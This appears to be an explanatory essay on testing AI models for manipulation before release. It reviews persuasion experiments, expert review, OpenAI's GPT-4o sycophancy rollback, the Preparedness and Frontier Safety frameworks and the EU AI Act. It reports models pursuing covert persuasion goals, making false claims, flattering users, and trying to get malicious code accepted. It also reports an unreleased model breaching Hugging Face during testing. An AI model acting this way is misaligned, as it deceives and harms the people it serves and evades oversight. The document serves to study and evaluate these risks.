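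The example is close to a real result. In the policy experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, 174 of 553 people (31%) who began on the opposite side changed sides after reading the cards. With a model that had only a covert goal, 232 of 508 (46%) did. The odds ratio was 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.35). If the interval had included 1, the data would have been compatible with no difference.

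### Results in policy, finance and health

The 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India each dealt with one subject. Those in policy considered a national proposal. Those in finance split an imaginary sum of money between a steady fund and a risky one. Those in health chose between two food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer known drawbacks.

Akbulut and colleagues measured four outcomes, including changing sides, strengthening a view and making a commitment. People who began on the opposite side counted as changing sides if they crossed the middle of the scale. The rest counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale. Everyone could then make a commitment by signing a petition in policy or asking to consult an adviser in finance and health.

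The last outcome involved money. In policy, participants could donate part of a $3 or £3 bonus (₹180 in India) to a campaign group. In finance, they could stake a smaller bonus on the split they had chosen. In health, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

The table gives the odds ratios against the cards. An asterisk marks those whose 95% confidence interval includes 1.

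| Outcome | Model's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | Covert goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79* |
| Changed sides | Told to manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Strengthened view | Covert goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Strengthened view | Told to manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04* |
| Made a commitment | Covert goal only | 1.25 | 1.16* | 1.05* |
| Made a commitment | Told to manipulate | 1.34 | 1.20* | 1.07* |
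| Gave or staked money | Covert goal only | 1.25* | 1.38 | 1.02* |
| Gave or staked money | Told to manipulate | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.16* |

The finance figures look the most alarming partly because the finance cards were weak. Only 17% of people strengthened their view after reading them, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health. With a covert goal, the model got 42% to strengthen their view in finance, fewer than in policy (55%) or health (50%). Its success at changing minds about the funds is harder to discount, because 62% changed sides with the model and 35% with the cards.

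In health, the model with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. The researchers suggest that safety training on health may have made the model less engaging. Participants rated its helpfulness 2.7 out of 5 in health, against 3.9 in finance and 4.3 in policy. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. A few invented reviews seem to have influenced participants quite easily, so the model's weak result isn't evidence that people are hard to influence about their health.

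The model changed people's actions less than their beliefs. In finance, it tripled the odds of changing sides but had no clear effect on whether people asked to see a financial adviser. In policy, 12% donated after reading the cards and 15% after talking to the model when it had a covert goal, a difference that chance could explain. The clearest effect on money was in finance, where 52% staked their bonus after the cards and 60% after the model. Even this result is ambiguous because people staked the bonus on their own final split, so the model may have made them more willing to invest without persuading them to favour its fund.

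Outcomes differed between countries on every measure in every subject, and India differed most. Participants there were more likely than those in Britain or the United States to make commitments and give money in policy and health, though fewer of them strengthened their views. But the researchers pooled people who had talked to the model with people who had read the cards, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or donate, rather than how much the model sways them. The policies and funds also differed between India and the other two countries. Still, testing only in Britain gives a developer little basis for predicting the result in India.

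### Why counting tactics doesn't measure influence

The number of manipulative tactics in the model's replies did not consistently predict how many people changed sides. In conversations about policy, an instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies containing a tactic, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to about 49%. With groups of this size, the true difference could be anything from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 9. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the extra tactics persuaded more people, but any such effect was proportionally much smaller than the increase in tactics.

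The instruction to manipulate made the model more persuasive in some other cases. In health, it raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%. Nobody counted the tactics used in those conversations, so it is unknown whether they caused the increase.

Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual policy conversations and found that people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on what the people or institutions around them said. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for testing many of them. A model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, and that resistance would then explain both the appeal and its failure to persuade.

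A reviewer who scores text by flagging fear appeals is recording attempts at manipulation, so the flags can't be used to rank models by how much they influence people. If a developer trains its model to stop using fear and guilt, the number of flagged tactics will fall, but the model may persuade just as many savers as before, or even more if the fear had been putting them off.

### Facts, true and false

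The largest experiments suggest that models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports experiments in which 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. In the average condition, a conversation moved opinions about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no persuasive conversation. For two of the models, conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

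The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the difference.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts of each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
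| OpenAI's later retraining of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

The researchers trained a second program on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick among drafts. With this help, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A developer's test of its own product does not measure what other people can do with a cheaper model.

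Changes that made models more persuasive generally also led them to make more factual claims, and often made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, conversations contained an average of 22 claims, about 30% of them inaccurate.

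The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. If the falsehoods are a by-product, a developer could make its model more accurate without making it much less persuasive, and a reviewer who checks facts would find fewer faults in it.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

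Listeners were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Expert reviewers with time to look things up should do better, but they would have to check about 11,000 claims to cover 300 such conversations.

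The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took part in these studies. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), published in December, summarises two years of its research, which included dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. It concludes that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. This isn't independent confirmation, because the research includes AISI's own contest with the debaters, but the number of participants makes it unlikely that the basic effect is due to chance.

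### Why a belief isn't enough

Testers who measure only people's opinions can misjudge what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about something else.

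The models and instructions that changed opinions most were different from the ones that got the most signatures. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16 points. An exploratory analysis suggests why. Opinions moved mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did, so a model can get someone to act without changing their mind.

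The evidence that the effects on opinions and actions are unrelated is weaker than it seems. In the first experiment, the correlation across 15 combinations of model and instructions was 0.05, but with so few combinations the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.5 would make opinions a poor guide to actions, so testers who care about what savers do with their pensions should include an action for them to take in the test.

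### How many people an experiment needs

People's opinions vary a lot, so detecting a small effect takes a large experiment. Suppose testers want to detect a shift of 2 points on a 100-point scale, and opinions have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 25. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 2² ≈ 2,450

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point shift. A 10-point shift would need only about 100 people per group. Halving the shift quadruples the number of people needed, so a 1-point shift would need 9,800 per group.

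If opinions were spread evenly around the midpoint and everyone moved 2 points, roughly 3 people in 100 would change sides. With 100 million users, that would be about 3 million people.

Asking for people's views beforehand means the experiment needs fewer participants. If their first and second answers had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first would reduce the number needed from 2,450 per group to about 880.

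A large company could afford these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues paid listeners about £12 an hour in the contest with debaters. At that rate, a 20-minute session with 4,900 people would cost about £20,000, and repeating the experiment for three subjects in each of three countries would cost about £176,000. Time is a bigger obstacle. The experiments on 707 issues ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and a developer may train several versions of a model in the weeks before a release. Testers could reserve the large experiments for major new models and use text scoring to compare the versions in between, though text scoring could miss a change in how persuasive the model is.

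### Paid volunteers and the real world

People in experiments are paid to listen, and critics doubt that the effects carry over to ordinary life. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) estimates that AI's overall ability to persuade is somewhere between a typical person's and a typical professional's. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments in contrived settings.

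*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for those effects in the American midterm elections and found very little. When one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7% of the voters replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about 2 or 3 in every 1,000 voters contacted. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted.

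The reply rate is good evidence that campaigns struggle to get people's attention. The polls are much weaker evidence, because pollsters can be wrong for many reasons and advertisements differ from conversations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also sees getting people's attention as a bottleneck, and thinks changing an existing view is even harder. Simon cites an estimate that, after accounting for the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but not revolutionary.

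Some evidence points the other way. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98% of human users. The forum's members read the replies without being paid, although they had asked for arguments. AISI also reports that, during a test in the summer of 2026, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. This shows that models can attempt manipulation outside a persuasion experiment, but not how often they succeed.

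The critics seem right about mass propaganda, but their argument is much weaker for chatbots that people choose to consult. A saver who asks a model to compare two funds is already giving it the attention that a campaign would struggle to get. How the result would change with a real pension is uncertain. People may be more careful with their own savings than with an imaginary £1,000, or they may trust a chatbot they have used for a year more than one they first used in a survey.

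Current results may also become outdated quickly. In December, Linch argued in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) that AI's influence is still well within the human range but reasonably likely to exceed it soon.

### Effects that fade

Most of the change in opinion disappears with time. In the experiments on 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, the model raised far more money for charity than canvassers did, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

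Some changes in belief last. Linch cites a study in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

A temporary change can also have permanent results. A saver who moves £50,000 into fund A on the day of the conversation may have forgotten the argument by spring, but the money will still be there. People also talk to chatbots repeatedly, and nobody knows whether this would sustain an effect or strengthen it. An experiment with a single conversation could therefore overstate the lasting harm from one conversation and understate the harm from a year of conversations.

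### What ethics rules out

Researchers can't ethically expose people to serious harm to test whether a model can manipulate them. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used fictitious products and small bonuses. Afterwards, participants had to watch a video and pass a quiz about the deception. The researchers regard small harms as an indicator of larger ones. That may be true, but a person who will stake £1 on a chatbot's advice won't necessarily stake a pension on it. Experiments like these also reveal little about people who are lonely, confused or in crisis, who may be the easiest to manipulate.

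The Reddit experiment shows that researchers give up some realism when they follow ethics rules. Its accounts freely posted false claims, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks this made it more realistic, since real manipulators don't ask for consent either.

Testers can measure a model's influence without leaving anyone worse off if they offer people a choice between equally good options, such as two equally good investment funds. But this can't show whether the model could get people to choose a terrible fund.

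### Influence without unfairness

A change in belief doesn't show that a model persuaded people unfairly. Savers who learn that fund A has lower charges should like it more, and a useful adviser will sometimes change people's minds. Models seem to persuade largely by giving information, so some of the measured effect is probably legitimate, though less of it is when a third of the claims are false.

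People's own impressions aren't enough to show whether a model manipulated them. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether the model had given them a balanced and objective view. In conversations about policy, the model with a covert goal scored 3.7 out of 5, although it had argued for one side throughout, and the model told to manipulate scored 3.5. Many of these people evidently didn't notice how one-sided the conversation was, and some might have objected if they had.

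A better experiment would give the control group a balanced comparison of the funds. If more savers chose fund A after talking to the model than after reading the comparison, someone would have to read the conversations to find out whether the difference came from a slanted description or from a good argument that the comparison had left out.

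## From "the reviewers found nothing" to a decision to release

Suppose expert reviewers read 300 of a new model's answers to savers and flag none as manipulative. The company then has to decide whether to release the model. The clean review supports a release only if several other things are true, and reviewers can't establish most of them by reading the answers.

### Five premises

The argument from the review to the release has five premises:

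1. The tests resembled real use.
2. Any manipulation would show in the text.
3. The reviewers would notice it.
4. They read enough outputs.
5. Whatever manipulation remains is tolerable.

To find out whether the tests resembled real use, a developer can compare the subjects, length and system prompts of test conversations with those of real conversations from an earlier model. It can also measure how often the model recognised a test. The comparison matters most when the product changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that the company first released only for limited internal use. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests. Those failures were unwanted actions rather than manipulation, but a test made up of single questions about pensions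 could just as easily miss a model that gradually wins a saver's trust over a month.

Experiments on people are the best evidence on whether manipulation is visible in the text. If answers that reviewers passed still move savers towards fund A more than a balanced comparison does, someone needs to find out why. Akbulut and colleagues didn't find a consistent link between manipulative tactics and changes in people's beliefs. They point out that a strong link would let testers estimate a model's effects before release by counting tactics.

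Planted controls show whether reviewers notice manipulation, provided some of the controls are subtle. The analysts who mostly followed an honest but one-sided agent give us reason to doubt that reviewers will notice it, although nobody had asked those analysts to look for slant.

Whether the reviewers read enough answers can mostly be settled by calculation. If they catch 60% of manipulative answers, finding none in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7%. Reading more answers lowers that limit but doesn't make the other premises more likely to be true. For example, if reviewers can't recognise a slanted comparison of two funds, their passing 30,000 of them is no more reassuring than their passing 300.

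Deciding how much manipulation is tolerable takes a value judgement as well as evidence. A rate of 1.7% would mean 17,000 manipulative answers in a million. The damage would be small if each one nudged a saver between two equally good funds, but disastrous if each one led a saver into a fund that cost them £70,000. Experts on manipulation can help estimate these consequences, but they have no special authority to decide how much harm is acceptable in exchange for a useful product.

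Moderate doubts about each premise add up. If a developer is 90% confident in each of the first four, and the doubts are independent, it should be only 66% confident in all four together. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that the review has a serious gap, not that the model is manipulative. If there is such a gap, the developer may know little more about the model than it did before the review.

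### What experts add

The case for expert review is still strong because experts can notice faults that nobody has built a test for. A program that counts eight tactics won't find a ninth, but a reviewer who has sold pensions may notice that the model always asks about a saver's retirement dreams just before recommending a fund.

Experts can also explain what is wrong. If a score for even-handedness falls from 96% to 93%, the engineers know only that something has changed, but an expert who reports that the model "praises the saver before every recommendation" has told them what to fix. Experts do this before the public uses the model, when acting on a mistaken objection usually only delays the release.

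OpenAI describes three forms of outside assessment: independent tests of the model, reviews of the company's testing methods, and experts trying the model on real tasks from their own fields. The reviews of methods are especially useful here because a reviewer who examines the whole procedure can ask whether the tests resembled real use, which reviewers usually can't tell from the outputs alone.

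An expert's objection is generally better evidence than an expert's approval, because anyone can check a complaint about a particular sentence, while a verdict of "harmless" includes nothing specific to check. A company should therefore be much more reluctant to dismiss a few objections than a few approvals, but OpenAI did the opposite in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release an update that flattered users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model in training for the kinds of answers users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act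 on impulse.

The expert testers who felt uneasy before the launch hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The automated tests and the user trial both looked good, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

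The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

So the reviewers had found something, even if they couldn't name it, and OpenAI's mistake was in how it weighed the evidence. The reviewers' unease was the only real evidence of sycophancy, because the automated tests didn't cover it and the user trial was poorly suited to detecting it. The trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to do well in such a trial.

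Suppose, using invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. Their unease raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 31%. If users approve of faulty updates as often as sound ones because the faulty ones flatter them, their approval leaves the probability at 31%. But a manager who assumes that users are ten times as likely to approve of a sound update would lower the estimate to about 4% and release the update.

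In OpenAI's defence, a vague feeling that something is off is hard to act on. With the same invented numbers, a company that cancelled every update its testers felt uneasy about would cancel about 14 sound updates for every 6 faulty ones. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch to investigate. For example, testers could have described a plainly bad plan to the old and new versions and compared how warmly each praised it. That would have taken very little time and might well have turned their unease into a specific finding.

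The episode also exposed a gap in OpenAI's launch criteria. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI had used its tests for deception more to track progress. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, based on qualitative signals even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The volunteers might like flattery as much as the earlier users did, so OpenAI would need to ask them more than whether they enjoyed the conversation.

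### OpenAI's persuasion rating

OpenAI once graded its models' power to persuade from "low" to "critical" under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It graded cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy on the same scale.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in its 2024 system card. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, examines how the company reached that rating. OpenAI set its thresholds in advance, compared the model's material with human-written articles and human speech, and measured opinions immediately and a week later. The model's voice was low risk, but its text "marginally" crossed into medium, so the single label covered two different results. Samadi warns that readers may remember the category and forget the qualification.

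The model was released despite a medium rating. The same test probably would not have caught the flattery in the April 2025 update a year later, because it measured whether the model could change opinions when asked to, while the updated model flattered people without being asked.

On April 15, 2025, nine days before that update began rolling out, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI didn't explain in that announcement which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. The last seems the most likely, since campaigns take time and people can change their minds back. OpenAI also left persuasion off a new list of risks for further research, which included models that deliberately underperform in tests.

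OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its written rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or as part of its rules on model development and use.

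OpenAI is changing the framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite in August 2026 because its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattack and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Neither reason involves persuasion, and the GPT-6.2 system card still includes no capability rating for persuasion.

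### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the other direction in September 2025, adding a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The current version, from April 2026, still calls the level exploratory and limits it to changes in belief and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts" that could reasonably lead to severe harm.

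The framework sets an alert threshold below the critical level, meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. If a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, Google DeepMind considers its severe risks acceptable and can release it. If it does reach the manipulation level, Google has to judge that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough, and support this with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe to deploy.

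The 2026 version also added lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons, such as chemical and biological ones, and models that might undermine human control, but none covers manipulation. A model that led a great many savers into slightly worse funds could therefore stay below every level in the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro changed people's minds more effectively than the non-AI material did, but it was not significantly better than earlier models and didn't reach the alert threshold. Google concluded that the model had not reached this critical level or any of the others, so it cleared the model for release. Google based this result on the model's effects on people because the framework concentrates on harmful outcomes. It published the rates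 of manipulative tactics later.

A measured effect on people is better evidence than a clean expert review, but the comparison with earlier models is weak reassurance. Suppose each new model moves opinions 1 point more than the last, and the experiments can reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. After five generations the effect would have grown by 5 points, even if no single step was statistically significant. A fixed alert threshold would eventually catch this, but Google's rules let it update the threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still far off.

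The rules are also unclear about who decides. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new version overall but finds that it relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The reviewer notes that Google doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. OpenAI had to resolve such a disagreement in April 2025. Its own framework is more specific about severe risks. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. But that procedure covers only the risks in the framework, and persuasion is no longer one of them.

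### What European law requires

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve company frameworks, note that new legislation increasingly treats such frameworks as a way to hold developers accountable. The European Union bans some manipulation by law and also has a voluntary code that covers manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". The same condition applies to the Article's ban on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.

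This condition makes the ban much narrower than most definitions of manipulation. A slanted comparison of two equally good funds would probably fall outside the ban, because the saver loses nothing. The same slant might fall within it if the favoured fund cost the saver nearly £70,000 by retirement. A reviewer who scored only the wording would give both comparisons the same mark.

Testers can't measure significant harm directly either, because they can't ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues point out that minor harm to each person could add up to large-scale harm across a society. A test before release can provide evidence of whether a model is likely to break the law, but a clean result can't prove that it won't.

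The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers how developers manage the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, publicly summarizes how the company follows the Code and also serves as the framework that California law requires. This document, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with examples such as influence operations and election interference. However, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own Preparedness Framework.

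The listing has had little practical effect on testing so far. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control) but none for manipulation. It says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and believes that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand.

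Part of the difficulty is that the usual measures of catastrophe don't suit manipulation. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If a model's slant cost a million savers $1,000 each, the total would reach $1 billion, but it would be hard to identify a single incident.

### A condition of release, or a matter for monitoring?

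OpenAI's argument for monitoring is strongest for organised propaganda. A student can harmlessly write a persuasive post about immigration for a debate, but publishing versions of it through 10,000 fake accounts is harmful. A reviewer who reads the post before the model's release can't tell how it will be used, but a company that monitors its service might notice the accounts.

Manipulation also tends to cause harm more slowly than a cyberattack, which gives a company time to respond. OpenAI, for example, restored the old GPT-4o within about five days. Google DeepMind cites the "lower velocity of harm" and society's ability to defend itself as reasons against very costly security for manipulative models, though it still wants to assess them before release. Most changes of opinion in experiments fade, so a company that acts quickly may prevent much of the lasting harm.

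It is also reasonable to be somewhat cautious about strict release conditions because the tests are poor. Experts disagree about borderline cases, and a reviewer with a modest false-alarm rate will flag many harmless answers. A company that had to hold back every model with a flagged answer might never release one. Holding back one model also achieves less if people can get an equally persuasive one elsewhere, and Google considers this when it judges the remaining risk.

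But usage rules can only restrain users, who aren't always the source of the problem. GPT-4o flattered users who had broken no rule, because OpenAI's training had made it do so. Likewise, a ban on political campaigning doesn't stop a model from steering savers towards fund A when they have asked for a neutral comparison. Only the developer can prevent the harm from faults like these, and a test before release is its first good opportunity to do so.

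Monitoring also depends on somebody noticing the problem. The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise it over a weekend, but a preference for one pension fund might attract no complaints, since each saver sees only their own answer. A company could find that preference by comparing recommendations across thousands of real conversations, which would give it far more data than any test before release. But it would have to decide to look, and the search would mean analysing what people say about their finances.

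The case for a release condition is much stronger for models that anyone can download. The developer can't see how people use such a model on their own computers, and it can't withdraw their copies. Google's framework acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may allow others to remove its safeguards. Testing before release may therefore be the developer's last chance to act.

A developer needs both approaches. Monitoring and usage rules work better against propagandists and fraudsters, whose intentions show in how they use the model. A release condition works better against flattery, slant and false urgency that nobody asked for. OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o episode are consistent with this division, because they would let a behavioural fault block a launch even though persuasion is no longer a tracked risk.

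A release condition can be useful without a precise pass mark. A company could require a written answer to every expert's objection before launch, stating what the testers investigated, what they found and who decided to go ahead. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain in April 2025 why a trial of how much users liked the model justified dismissing the testers' unease.
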